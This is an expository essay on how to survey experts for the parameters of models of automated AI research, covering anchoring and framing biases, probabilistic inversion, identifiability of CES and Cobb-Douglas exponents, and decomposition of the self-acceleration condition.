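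The question about the slow company is still useful for challenging the claim that compute alone determines progress, because anyone who believes that should expect the slow company to do about as well as today's. To estimate a multiplier, a surveyor would learn more by asking about both the slow company and the automated one. Someone who expects the slow company to be 30 times slower and the automated one to be twice as fast has described a curve that bends sharply, and can then explain why she thinks it bends.

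### Numbers and details inside the question

A number that respondents have just seen can pull their estimates towards it, an effect called anchoring. In the best-known experiment, from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent after a 10 and 45 per cent after a 65.

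Numbers in AI surveys are seldom clearly irrelevant to the question. An expert who gives a multiplier near 25 after reading AI 2027 may have found its reasoning convincing, or may have given the first number that came to mind. Experts also can't avoid the numbers in the arguments and scenarios they are asked about. The AI Impacts argument about a feedback loop contains the phrase "more than an order of magnitude", and the scenario with 30 copies of each employee contains the number 30 twice.

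Giving respondents examples can change their answers even more. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Their estimates differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was worded, and were much lower when they saw example odds of other improbable events. This is an extreme case, since the respondents were not experts and very small probabilities are hard to express. AI researchers work with numbers every day, so their answers would probably change less.

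Surveyors sometimes list ranges and ask for the probability of each. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Fox and Clemen showed that people's probabilities lean towards an equal share for each range, however the possibilities are divided. They propose that people begin with equal shares and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis also showed it.

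Here are two ways to divide up the multiplier, with the probabilities that someone would give if she never moved away from equal shares:

| Ranges offered | Probability of more than 10 |
|---|---|
| below 2; 2 to 5; 5 to 10; above 10 | 25% |
| below 2; 2 to 10; 10 to 100; 100 to 1,000; above 1,000 | 60% |

A real expert would adjust, so the gap would be smaller. But Fox and Clemen found that knowledge reduces the bias, and nobody knows much about this parameter, so estimates of it may be especially biased.

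Extra detail in a scenario shows respondents what the surveyor means, but it can also make an event seem more likely, even though adding a condition can't make it more likely. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. One group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a suspension, and gave a higher figure than the group asked about a suspension alone.

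The AI Impacts surveys contain a similar case. In 2023, respondents gave a median probability of 5 per cent that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. When the question specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, the median was 10 per cent. The mean was also higher, at 19.4 against 16.2 per cent. Loss of control is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so the narrower question should not have received the higher probability. Grace and colleagues treat the answers as mostly consistent, which is fair if the aim is to show that respondents take the risk seriously, but a modeller who needs a number for an equation can't ignore a twofold difference between the medians.

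When a question asks experts to estimate a multiplier, a vivid description of tireless digital researchers risks making the gains easier to imagine than the queues for chips. A balanced scenario needs to describe the remaining shortages in as much detail as the gains.

### Rewriting a bad question

Suppose a surveyor has drafted this question:

> How much faster will AI progress be once AI research is automated: 2, 5, 10 or more than 10 times?

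It leaves out the baseline, the amount of AI labour, the supply of chips and the meaning of progress. Here is a better version:

> Company A is the leading AI company as of 1 October 2026. It keeps its current researchers, chips and AI tools. Company B starts with the same algorithms and the same chips for experiments and training, but AI systems do all of its research. They are equivalent to 10 copies of each of company A's researchers, thinking 10 times as fast, and they run on separate chips. Neither company can obtain more chips or use outside research. Progress means reducing the compute needed to train a model as capable as the best one on that date. How many months would company B need to make the progress that company A makes in its first 12? Give a time that you think company B has a 5% chance of beating, then one it has a 95% chance of beating, and then one it has a 50% chance of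 beating. Divide 12 by each answer to get a multiplier, and change any answer that no longer matches what you believe. Answer for these two companies even if you think company B will never exist.

Company A, which uses today's AI tools, is a baseline that respondents know. A model that requires a comparison with no AI also needs an estimate of how much today's tools already speed up progress. If company B is four times as fast as company A, and today's tools multiply progress by 1.3, company B is 5.2 times as fast as a company with no AI. Specifying the date of company A's tools keeps the baseline the same when the surveyor repeats the question next year.

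The scenario gives the number of copies and their speed separately because adding copies leads to duplicated work and speeding them up doesn't. Holding the chips fixed stops respondents from including the effect of a larger budget, and providing separate chips to run the AI systems makes clear that their research labour doesn't use up compute for experiments. Defining progress as a reduction in training compute makes respondents less likely to give a labour speedup by mistake. It also limits the result to software, so a modeller who wants the overall pace of AI progress has to account for larger training runs separately.

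The draft also doesn't specify a period, although several of Forethought's interviewees gave different multipliers for different periods. Twelve months of normal progress is short enough for respondents to compare with a year they remember. But an answer about those twelve months is a poor guide to the next ten years' worth of progress, which would need a separate question.

Respondents answer in months because they know how long research takes. Dividing 12 months by their answer gives the speed multiplier, and they can check this result without relying on intuition about speed. The division reverses the order of the quantiles. If a respondent gives a 5% quantile of 1 month, a 95% quantile of 10 months and a median of 3 months, her multiplier has a 95% quantile of 12, a 5% quantile of 1.2 and a median of 4. She gives the two extremes first so that her median can't anchor them. Blank spaces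 replace the draft's list of 2, 5 and 10, which offered both anchors and ranges. The numbers in the scenario could still act as anchors, but without them respondents would have to invent their own scenarios.

The last line of the question separates the size of the speedup from the chance that anyone will build such a company. Some of Forethought's interviewees struggled to stick to a scenario they found implausible, and one line may not prevent this. Asking respondents what would limit company B would show whether they had kept its chips fixed.

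If the sample is large enough, the surveyor can show a randomly chosen half of the respondents the same two companies but ask them for the multiplier directly. The two groups' medians should agree after conversion. If they are 4 and 8, the answer format alone has changed the estimate by a factor of two, and the modeller should give the parameter a range at least that wide.

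## Asking about observable quantities and inferring the parameter

A researcher may have no idea what value the CES exponent p should take, but remember roughly how much her team slowed down when a third of its members left. Many statisticians and risk analysts would ask her only about the slowdown, because they think experts should judge observable quantities and analysts should calculate the parameters from the answers. In *Probabilistic Inversion of Expert Judgments in the Quantification of Model Uncertainty*, Kraan and Bedford (2005) take the strict view that experts can assess observable quantities but not abstract model parameters.

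For decades, statisticians have advised asking experts about observable quantities rather than parameters. *elicito* (Bockting and Bürkner, 2025) cites a 1980 paper by Kadane and colleagues for the point that model parameters often mean little to subject experts. As Mikkola and colleagues recount, Kadane and Wolfson (1998) distinguished structural elicitation, in which the expert judges the parameters themselves, from predictive elicitation, in which she judges what outcome to expect under given conditions.

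Risk analysts applied the same idea to nuclear accidents. In the 1990s, the European Commission and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission consulted experts about the uncertainty in computer models of what happens after a reactor releases radioactive material. *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke and Goossens, 1999) drew on this work and set out two "golden rules". Analysts should ask for quantities that are observable or potentially observable, and should phrase each question the way the expert thinks about the subject.

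### Plume widths instead of coefficients

The accident models have to estimate how far a radioactive plume spreads sideways as the wind carries it away. They use a simple curve:

spread = A × distance^B

Scientists get A and B by fitting the curve to tracer experiments, in which they release a substance and follow it through the air. The curve doesn't follow from any physical law. If spread and distance are in metres, A is in metres to the power 1 − B, so the units of A depend on B. Nobody has an intuition for such a quantity, but the experts had seen measurements of real plumes, so the analysts asked them for the spread at five distances between 500 metres and 30 kilometres.

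Another model divides the soil into layers and uses a coefficient for how fast radioactive material moves from each layer to the next. The analysts asked how long half of the material in the top centimetre would take to pass below a given depth.

Questions like these have another advantage, which Kraan (2002) calls model independence in *Probabilistic Inversion in Uncertainty Analysis and related topics*. An expert who thinks the curve is too simple can still estimate the spread at 10 kilometres, using any model she prefers. Her answer would remain usable if the modeller later replaced the curve, but an estimate of A would not.

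Asking about observable quantities also makes it easier to see what experts disagree about. Cooke and Goossens distinguish uncertainty, which observation can remove, from ambiguity, which clearer language can remove. If two experts give different values for p, they may expect different things to happen, or they may only mean different things by "compute". But if they disagree about how many months a precisely described project will take, they expect different things to happen.

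### Parameters with a plain meaning

Some parameters are themselves observable, and the rule allows direct questions about them. One example from the accident models is deposition velocity, which describes how quickly radioactive material settles on a surface such as pasture. Scientists can measure it, so Cooke and Goossens let experts estimate it directly. A parameter of a statistical model can also be a long-run frequency, such as how often it rains on days with an average temperature of 20°C. Anyone can estimate that frequency by counting days.

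At least one parameter of the research models comes close to this standard. The elasticity of research output with respect to labour, at today's mix of labour and compute, is the percentage by which a company's research output would rise if it had 1 per cent more researchers and the same chips. An expert can estimate that percentage without knowing about Cobb-Douglas or CES functions. The exponent p is harder to put into words because it describes how that percentage changes as labour and compute get further out of balance.

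Mikkola and colleagues found that most elicitation research asks for parameters or quantities directly related to them, despite the strict rule of asking only about observable quantities. They want methods that accept both kinds of answer. There is good reason to accept both because, as Bockting and Bürkner point out, information about a parameter can be very useful for fitting a model but hard for the expert to interpret, while information about outcomes is easy to interpret but often reveals little about any single parameter.

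Questions about observable quantities also give the expert more to do, because an outcome usually depends on many things the question doesn't specify, and she has to include her uncertainty about all of them in her answer. The date at which machines outperform people at every task is observable, but a modeller can infer little about any single parameter from it. To be useful, a question has to concern an outcome that is observable and that depends mainly on the parameter the modeller wants.

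### From the answer back to the parameter

In predictive elicitation, the modeller starts with an equation that connects what he wants to what the expert can judge:

p(y) = ∫ p(y|θ) p(θ) dθ

Here θ is the parameter, y is the observable quantity, and p(θ) is the probability distribution over the parameter. The model supplies p(y|θ), the probability of each outcome for a given value of θ. Weighting these probabilities by p(θ) and adding them up over all values of θ gives p(y), the distribution over outcomes. The expert provides p(y), or a few quantiles of it, and the modeller looks for a p(θ) that produces it.

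This example uses invented numbers. Suppose extra labour is worth either little or a lot, and a company doubles its research staff and wants to finish a project within six months. According to the model, the chance of success is 10 per cent if labour is worth little and 70 per cent if it is worth a lot. An expert who has never thought about the parameter puts the chance of success at 40 per cent. If q is her implied probability that labour is worth a lot, then 0.10 × (1 − q) + 0.70 × q = 0.40, so q is one half.

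One way the calculation can fail is if the expert says 80 per cent. The model never gives a chance above 70 per cent, so no value of q, and no distribution over q, can match her answer.

The opposite problem arises if the parameter can also take a middle value, at which the chance of success is 40 per cent. Her answer is then consistent with certainty about the middle value, an even split between the extremes, or any mixture of the two. Statisticians call this a lack of identifiability. Thinking more carefully about the same question won't help, because all these distributions give the same answer.

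### Probabilistic inversion step by step

Real models have too many possible parameter values for such a simple calculation, so analysts use simulation. In probabilistic inversion, they look for a distribution over parameters that makes the model reproduce the experts' distribution over its outputs. A version that works by reweighting has four steps:

1. The modeller draws many parameter values from a broad starting distribution.
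2. He runs the model once for each draw and records the output.
3. He gives the draws unequal weights, chosen so that the weighted outputs match the experts' quantiles.
4. He reads off the weighted parameter values, which are the distribution he wanted.

In the scenario from Forethought's interviews, research labour rises 900-fold, and the interviewees expected this to make progress 2 to 20 times faster. They gave a range, not quantiles, so this example can only illustrate the method. Let 2 and 20 be one expert's 5% and 95% quantiles, and add an invented median of 6. Assume that compute stays at today's level and that AI progress follows the Cobb-Douglas function, so the speedup is 900^a.

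The modeller draws 1,000 values of the exponent a, spread evenly between 0 and 1. A speedup of 2 corresponds to an exponent of ln 2/ln 900, or 0.10, and a speedup of 20 to ln 20/ln 900, or 0.44.

| Speedup | Exponent a | Number of draws | Expert's probability | Weight per draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 2 | below 0.10 | 102 | 5% | 0.49 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.10 to 0.26 | 161 | 45% | 2.8 |
| 6 to 20 | 0.26 to 0.44 | 177 | 45% | 2.5 |
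| above 20 | above 0.44 | 560 | 5% | 0.09 |

A weight of 1 would leave a draw's influence unchanged. More than half of the draws give speedups above 20, which the expert considers unlikely, so each of those draws gets very little weight. After weighting, the median exponent is 0.26, and 90 per cent of the probability lies between 0.10 and 0.44. With one parameter and one question, the modeller could have converted the three quantiles directly, but he needs the weights when there are several of each.

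All the draws within each row have the same weight because of the modeller's starting distribution. The expert didn't say that an exponent of 0.11 is as likely as one of 0.25. Kraan and Bedford use a principle called minimum information, which chooses the distribution closest to the starting one among all those that fit. This always gives a definite result and avoids adding claims that nobody made. But wherever the expert's answers don't restrict the parameters, the final distribution reflects the modeller's own assumptions.

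Kraan shows how much can depend on such choices. He used two computer programs to infer A and B from the same expert quantiles for plume spread and the same curve. PARFUM finds a distribution for each question separately and averages those distributions, while PREJUDICE searches for weights that fit all the answers at once. The table gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, with spread in metres.

| | Experts | PARFUM | PREJUDICE |
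|---|---|---|---|
| Spread at 500 m | 33; 95; 195 | 33; 87; 209 | 34; 96; 194 |
| Spread at 10 km | 448; 1,220; 3,370 | 437; 1,200; 3,200 | 449; 1,260; 3,360 |
| A | not asked | 0.11; 0.31; 0.99 | 0.02; 0.42; 3.5 |
| B | not asked | 0.81; 0.88; 0.97 | 0.59; 0.86; 1.19 |

Both programs reproduce the experts' answers fairly well, and PREJUDICE does so better. But its 95% quantile for A is more than three times as high as PARFUM's, partly because it started with a wider spread of draws. A and B are also almost unrelated in PARFUM's result, with a rank correlation of −0.06, while in PREJUDICE's a high A nearly always comes with a low B, and the correlation is −0.90.

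A modeller who uses such a study therefore has to keep each draw of A paired with its draw of B, because copying only the two ranges can lead to badly wrong results. Combining PREJUDICE's 95% quantile for A with its 95% quantile for B, for example, gives a plume spread of about 200 kilometres at a distance of 10 kilometres.

### When no weights fit

Sometimes no set of weights reproduces the answers. The simplest cause is a starting distribution that is too narrow. If the modeller in the 900-fold example had drawn exponents only between 0 and 0.3, no draw would have given a speedup above 8, so he could not have matched a 95% quantile of 20. Kraan developed a version of PREJUDICE that checks for this and extends the range of the draws.

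A wider range doesn't help if the model conflicts with the answers. Suppose the same expert's median estimate is that doubling a company's research labour, with compute unchanged, would make progress 1.5 times as fast. In the Cobb-Douglas function, that speedup requires an exponent of 0.58. Half of the weight would have to lie above 0.58, but her answer about the 900-fold increase leaves only 5 per cent above 0.44, so no weights can satisfy both answers.

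This failure shows that the expert doesn't believe in a constant exponent. Her two medians fit a CES function with a at 0.63 and p at −0.53, in which unlimited labour would speed up progress about 6.5 times. The modeller could adopt that function or ask her whether she holds both views. He could also accept a compromise, as the program PARFUM does. PARFUM nearly always returns a result, but a compromise can hide that the expert's answers don't fit the equation.

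Cooke and Goossens recommend developing and testing the inversion before settling on the questions. Someone modelling AI research can test it in an afternoon by making up plausible answers and checking whether the model's equations can reproduce them.

### Letting software search for the distribution

Mikkola and colleagues found that nearly all research on asking about observables was tied to particular kinds of model, so modellers with unusual equations had to build their own methods. The elicito package, which Bockting and Bürkner released in 2025, accepts any model that users can write as a suitable simulation in Python.

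The user gives elicito the experts' answers, for example the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles of an observable quantity, and either chooses a type of distribution for each parameter or lets a neural network learn the shape. The software then draws parameters, simulates the observable quantity and measures how far the simulated quantiles are from the experts'. It adjusts the distribution slightly to reduce the mismatch and repeats these steps, typically hundreds of times. Probabilistic inversion keeps the same draws and changes their weights, whereas elicito changes the distribution that the draws come from. The software can also combine answers about observable quantities with answers about parameters.

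The search for the smallest mismatch returns a distribution even when that mismatch is large, so Bockting and Bürkner advise users to compare the final simulated quantiles with the ones the experts gave. They also warn that the experts' answers are typically not enough to single out one distribution. Users should repeat the search from different starting points, collect the distributions that fit about equally well, and show them to the expert. If she finds some of them implausible, the modeller needs to ask her more questions. Otherwise, he can choose one or average them.

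Averaging is the weakest part of this advice, because how often the search ends at a particular distribution depends on the starting points and the algorithm, not on how likely that distribution is to be right. Reporting the results separately would be more honest, at least when they lead to different forecasts.

### What "twice as fast" leaves open

The choice between distributions matters a great deal for the 900-fold scenario. Suppose an expert is certain that progress would be exactly twice as fast. Under Cobb-Douglas, her answer gives a labour exponent of 0.10. But the CES function has two parameters, and many pairs of values produce the same answer:

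| p | a | Labour ×2 | Labour ×900 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0.10 | 1.07 | 2 | no ceiling |
| −0.25 | 0.19 | 1.13 | 2 | 2.4 |
| −0.5 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 2 | 2.1 |
| −0.73 | 0.40 | 1.27 | 2 | 2.0 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 2 | 2.0 |

In the top row, more labour would keep raising the pace of progress without limit, though slowly. In the row with p at −0.73, a 900-fold increase brings nearly all the possible gain, and no amount of extra labour would speed progress up by much more than a factor of two. Even if the expert is right about the effect of a 900-fold increase, the modeller still won't know which row is correct. Higher answers have the same problem. A speedup of 20 fits a Cobb-Douglas exponent of 0.44, but it also fits a CES function with a at 0.61 and p at −0.2, which limits the speedup to a factor of about 106.

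A question about doubling labour distinguishes the rows. If the expert expects a speedup of 1.07, her two answers fit Cobb-Douglas, and if she expects 1.27, they fit the CES function with a = 0.40. The two questions complement each other because the effect of a small change in labour depends almost entirely on a, and once a is known, the effect of a large change determines p.

Doubling is also much closer to experience, since a research manager may have seen her own team double in size. Research managers are the obvious people to ask, and there is already a proposal to survey them. But they would have to notice a small difference. A year's progress takes 11.2 months with a speedup of 1.07 and 9.5 months with a speedup of 1.27. Real teams also get more chips as they grow, so the manager would have to estimate the effect of the chips from memory and subtract it. If her range for doubling is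 1.05 to 1.35, every row of the table remains possible.

Even good quantiles for both questions don't show whether the expert thinks a high value for one goes with a high value for the other. She might give a range of 1.07 to 1.27 for doubling and 2 to 20 for the 900-fold increase. The modeller also needs to know how the two are related, because compute is a severe bottleneck if doubling helps a lot and the 900-fold increase helps little, but not if both help a lot.

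Asking her for a correlation coefficient would be a mistake, because even trained statisticians find correlations hard to estimate. The nuclear study put the question in terms of observable events. For research labour, the equivalent question would be, "If the speedup from doubling turned out to be above your median, what is the probability that the speedup from the 900-fold increase would also be above your median?" Cooke and Goossens report that experts quickly became comfortable with such questions.

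Asking about a third size of increase would test the equation itself. If the answers for doubling and for a 900-fold increase are 1.27 and 2, the CES function predicts a speedup of 1.7 from a tenfold increase. If an expert says 1.3, this function can't describe their beliefs. Mikkola and colleagues recommend asking for more than the minimum number of answers, since the extra answers allow for imprecision in each one.

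Forethought's own interviews allow a check of this sort, because the interviewer asked about several lengths of time. In the simplest Cobb-Douglas model, 900 times the labour multiplies the pace of progress by the same factor over any period, so the implied exponent should be constant. It varies in the answers of Researchers 1 and 4. Researcher 1's answers imply an exponent of 0.06 for three years' worth of progress and 0.16 for thirty, while Researcher 4's imply 0.34 for three years' worth and between 0.13 and 0.18 for ten.

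Growth in compute may explain part of this, since compute keeps growing in the interview scenario. That growth cancels out of the speedup in a Cobb-Douglas model, but not in a CES model, where more compute relieves the bottleneck. With a at 0.40 and p at −0.73, 900 times the labour doubles the pace of research at today's level of compute. Once compute has grown tenfold, the same increase in labour makes research 7.8 times as fast as it would be with ordinary labour and the same compute. If an expert gives "twice as fast" as an average over ten years and a modeller reads it as a statement about today, the modeller will infer the wrong ceiling.

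### Observable, but only in a laboratory that nobody has seen

The speedup from 900 times as much labour counts as observable under the formal rule. Kraan calls a quantity observable if a physical procedure could determine its value, even an impractical one. Cooke and Goossens say that expert judgement is for experiments that are physically possible but that nobody can carry out because of cost, morality or scale, and they compare these to thought experiments in physics. Comparing two companies that are identical except that one is staffed by digital copies would be such an experiment.

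The rule was meant to keep experts close to what they know, but it doesn't do that here. The plume experts hadn't seen the accident in question, but they had seen plumes spread over comparable distances, whereas no AI researcher has seen a laboratory with even ten times the labour and the same chips. The scenario arguably breaks the other golden rule, because even a well-phrased question would have no relevant experience to draw on.

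Weather forecasts show that experts don't judge all observable quantities equally well. Cooke and Goossens describe a reanalysis of six years of Dutch forecasts, in which experts gave probabilities for rain, visibility and wind up to 30 hours ahead. Their probabilities were much better calibrated for the first 12 hours than for later ones, although tomorrow's rain is just as observable as this evening's. The forecasters also had scientific models that worked better over short periods. For the automated laboratory, experts have neither a record of similar cases nor a tested model.

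Probabilistic inversion works as smoothly on poor answers as on good ones. *Expert judgement and uncertainty quantification for climate change*, for example, uses it to combine two existing analyses of Antarctic ice loss over the twenty-first century. Nobody has seen that outcome yet, but measurements of the ice will gradually test the forecasts. Five guesses about a fully automated laboratory, which nobody has seen either, would also produce a smooth distribution over a and p. It would look as credible as the one for the ice sheet, even though the calculation only makes the parameters consistent with the guesses.

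### A correct answer and the wrong equation

A modeller can also infer the wrong parameter from a correct answer. Suppose progress follows the CES function with a = 0.40 and p = −0.73, and a research manager correctly says that doubling labour would make progress 1.27 times as fast. A modeller who assumes Cobb-Douglas would infer an exponent of 0.34 and predict that 900 times the labour would make progress about ten times as fast, when it would actually be twice as fast. Asking more managers would only make the modeller more confident in the wrong exponent.

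The error is much smaller if he asks about the situation he wants to forecast. If he gets the correct answer of 2 for the 900-fold increase, he infers an exponent of 0.10. That exponent is also wrong, but it gives the right speedup for that laboratory. His model is still wrong for increases of other sizes. It predicts 1.07 instead of 1.27 for a doubling, so it understates how much the early stages of automation would help. It predicts 3.2 for a 90,000-fold increase, when the true figure is still about 2.

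Kraan says that parameter distributions from probabilistic inversion include uncertainty about the model as well as about the parameters, because the experts don't have to use the model when they answer. This holds for the conditions the experts judged. The inferred distributions of A and B are wide enough to reproduce the experts' uncertainty about plumes between 500 metres and 30 kilometres, but nothing in the procedure ensures that they are wide enough for 300 kilometres.

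AI modellers therefore face a choice that the plume analysts mostly avoided. They can ask about doubling, which experts have some experience of, but then they have to trust an equation over a range where nobody has tested it. If they ask about the 900-fold increase instead, they rely less on the equation, but the answers are close to guesses. Asking about both, and about a tenfold increase in between, would at least show which equations are inconsistent with the experts' beliefs. It would not show that the beliefs about the largest increase are right, and scoring the same experts on questions with known answers could test them only on smaller changes.

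## Breaking a parameter into parts that can be measured

When experts have no experience of a situation, a modeller can try decomposition, which means splitting a hard estimate into several easier ones and combining them with a formula. Psychologists have tested decomposition on quantities with known answers, so there is some evidence about when it works.

### Rolls of film and bushels of wheat

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 business-school students about quantities such as the number of packs of Polaroid colour film that Americans used in 1970. About half of the students answered directly. The rest estimated the population, the size of the average family, the share of families with a camera, the share of those with a Polaroid, and how much film each owner used. To measure the error, the researchers divided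 the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller. A perfect answer scores 1, and an answer ten times too high or too low scores 10. These are the median errors in one group of 50 students:

| Quantity | Direct estimate | Decomposed estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Families in the US | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| High-school dropouts | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Polaroid colour film | 10.2 | 7.0 |
| Tobacco production | 18.0 | 7.4 |
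| Postcards sent to a radio contest | 831 | 148 |

Across three groups, decomposition gave a larger median error in only one of 13 comparisons, and it generally helped most with the questions students knew least about. But errors could still be large even when decomposition reduced them. Half of the students who decomposed the postcard question were wrong by a factor of about 148 or more.

Later experiments were less encouraging. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) gave 280 people ten estimation problems. Six of the answers had at least seven digits, and decomposition reduced the error for five of them. For the yearly number of car accidents in the US, the typical error fell from a factor of 93 to 1.9. The other four answers had at most four digits, and decomposition increased the error for three of them. For the yearly number of Argentine immigrants to the US, the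 typical error rose from a factor of 5 to 47. People disagreed as much about each part of that question as about the answer itself, so splitting it up compounded the errors.

MacGregor and Armstrong concluded that decomposition helps when the answer is both very uncertain and extreme in size, and when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. Davidson's training requirement of 10^36 operations is a good candidate under the first condition, while a research speedup multiplier between 2 and 20 is a poor one. However, whether a number is extreme depends on its units, and AI researchers are more used to large numbers than the people in these experiments.

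The second test matters more. In a 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, MacGregor advises forecasters to decompose only if they can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole. They can't compare accuracy for a parameter that nobody has observed, and confidence is a weak substitute. People who decomposed the 1994 problems expected 33 per cent of their answers to fall within 10 per cent of the truth, but only 9 per cent did. People who answered directly were also overconfident. They expected 39 per cent of their answers to fall within that range, and 11 per cent did.

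### Errors that point the same way

A common argument for decomposition is that errors in the parts tend to cancel out, which happens only if the errors are reasonably independent. MacGregor and Armstrong give the simplest case of errors compounding instead, in which two factors are each 20 per cent too high and their product is 44 per cent too high.

Suppose a parameter is the product of three factors, and the error in the natural logarithm of each has a standard deviation of 0.5. This means that a typical estimate of a factor is wrong by a multiple of about 1.65. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the variance of the total error is:

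variance = 3 × 0.5² + 6 × ρ × 0.5²

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two factors. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance:

| Correlation (ρ) | Standard deviation of the log-error | Typical error as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 2.4 |
| 0.46 | 1.20 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.40 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 4.5 |

If a direct guess at the parameter has a log-error of 1.2, decomposition is more accurate when the factors' errors are independent and less accurate when their correlation is 0.8. The two methods are equally accurate at a correlation of 0.46. So decomposition can be less accurate than a direct guess even when every factor is much easier to estimate than the parameter.

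High correlations between errors are plausible in AI forecasting, because someone who expects a lot from AI will probably guess high for every factor. This may be one reason why AI 2027 got 417 when it multiplied its guesses, a result it rejected as too high. A modeller can't measure the correlation between errors without knowing the true values, but he can check whether experts who give high answers for one factor also give high answers for the others. He can also ask different people about different factors. For example, an engineer might estimate how much faster coding has become, while a finance officer reports how much the company spends on compute.

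### Three factors behind a self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues apply decomposition to their condition for progress to accelerate with no growth in staff or chips, which is that the direct effect of existing algorithms and the loop through capable AI add up to more than one. To make this measurable, they assume that human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute combine into a single quantity, research effort. They then subtract the direct effect from both sides and divide by what remains on the right, which gives a product:

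returns to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The rearrangement works only if the direct effect is below one, as it has been in older industries.

The first factor combines how much extra effort speeds up discovery with how much harder discovery becomes as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency grows at a steady rate, the extra effort each year must offset the extra difficulty. The factor then equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled every year, so the factor is about 1.

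They get the third factor from Epoch AI's data on how Epoch Capabilities Index scores rise with training compute. A tenfold increase in compute goes with a rise of about 15 points, which gives the factor a value of about 6.5 when they express capability as the exponential of the index. They assume that a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute.

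The second factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or 0.154, which is the threshold of about 15 per cent per point.

That threshold depends on the estimate used for growth in algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues list several, including one of tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the first factor is ln 10/ln 3, or 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent. Their estimate of the actual response, 9 per cent, is above this threshold, so using a different published figure reverses the conclusion.

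Other uncertainties raise the threshold. Research effort includes the compute companies use to run AI researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to coding with AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out because nobody outside the companies knows what share of spending goes to this compute. If research effort has been growing faster than they assume, the same algorithmic progress implies lower returns to research.

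Errors in the first and third factors may partly cancel. Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the growth in capability that extra compute doesn't explain. If they overestimate the effect of compute, the third factor will be too high, but they will credit too little progress to algorithms, so the first will be too low. Another error would inflate both factors. Some evidence suggests that many algorithmic improvements help mainly at larger scales of training. If so, better algorithms would achieve less with a fixed supply of chips, as the condition assumes, than past progress suggests.

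### Where the 9 per cent comes from

The second factor is the hardest to measure, and Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for it. They make a rough estimate by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which is 16 points away on the index. At the start of the period between the two models, studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. For the end of the period, they use the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and dividing it by 16 gives 0.087, or about 9 per cent per point.

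They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. The table shows how the result changes with lower values, including the estimates from Redwood Research and Kwa:

| Uplift over 16 points | Response per point | Product of the three factors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Redwood Research) | 2.7% | 0.18 |
| 2 | 4.3% | 0.28 |
| 2.5 (Kwa) | 5.7% | 0.37 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff) | 8.7% | 0.56 |
| 11.7 | 15.4% | 1.00 |

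An uplift of 2 instead of 4 cuts the response in half. Staff would need to have become almost 12 times as productive to reach the threshold. Treating uplift as research effort also makes the result too high, because labour is only one part of research. If a fourfold labour speedup makes progress 1.75 times as fast, as Redwood Research calculates, the response is only 3.5 per cent per point.

Today's response could be much stronger than the average over 16 points. Suppose the uplift was 2 after the first 12 points and 4 after all 16 (invented numbers). The response over the last four points would then be (ln 2)/4, or 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the response has been rising, so 9 per cent may be too low for the present, even though it may also be too high as an average. The two numbers behind it also refer to different models, since Anthropic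 published the fourfold figure with Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

A randomised comparison of two models would avoid most of these problems. METR's pilot on a fixed research task found that people worked 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6. To illustrate with invented gaps, the response would be about 7 per cent per point if the models were eight points apart, and about 12 per cent if they were five points apart. This is still a labour speedup on one task, but it measures the effect of better AI, as the second factor requires.

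Budgets offer another way to estimate the second factor. If a company divides its money sensibly, the share it spends on running AI researchers shows how much research effort responds to having more of them. Multiplying this share by a measure of how far capability can replace quantity gives the second factor. Cunningham and colleagues put that measure between 0.15 and 0.3, based on research Epoch AI published in 2023. At 0.3, a company would have to spend just over half its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold, while at 0.15 even the whole budget would fall slightly short.

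They think the actual share is still low. A share of 10 per cent would imply a response of 1.5 to 3 per cent per point, far below the 9 per cent from self-reports. MacGregor's review recommends decomposing the same quantity in more than one way, which here reveals the disagreement. The figure from 2023 could be out of date, or the self-reports could be too high. If companies published what they spend on running AI for research, at least one of the unknowns would disappear.

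### Twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both

To find out whether a shortage of compute would hold back automated research, a company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute. Cunningham and colleagues consider this the ideal test, but an expensive one. It would cost less if AI supplied the extra labour. The cheapest option is to survey research managers about how much more progress they would make with

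- twice the researchers and the same compute,
- twice the compute and the same researchers, or
- twice as much of both.

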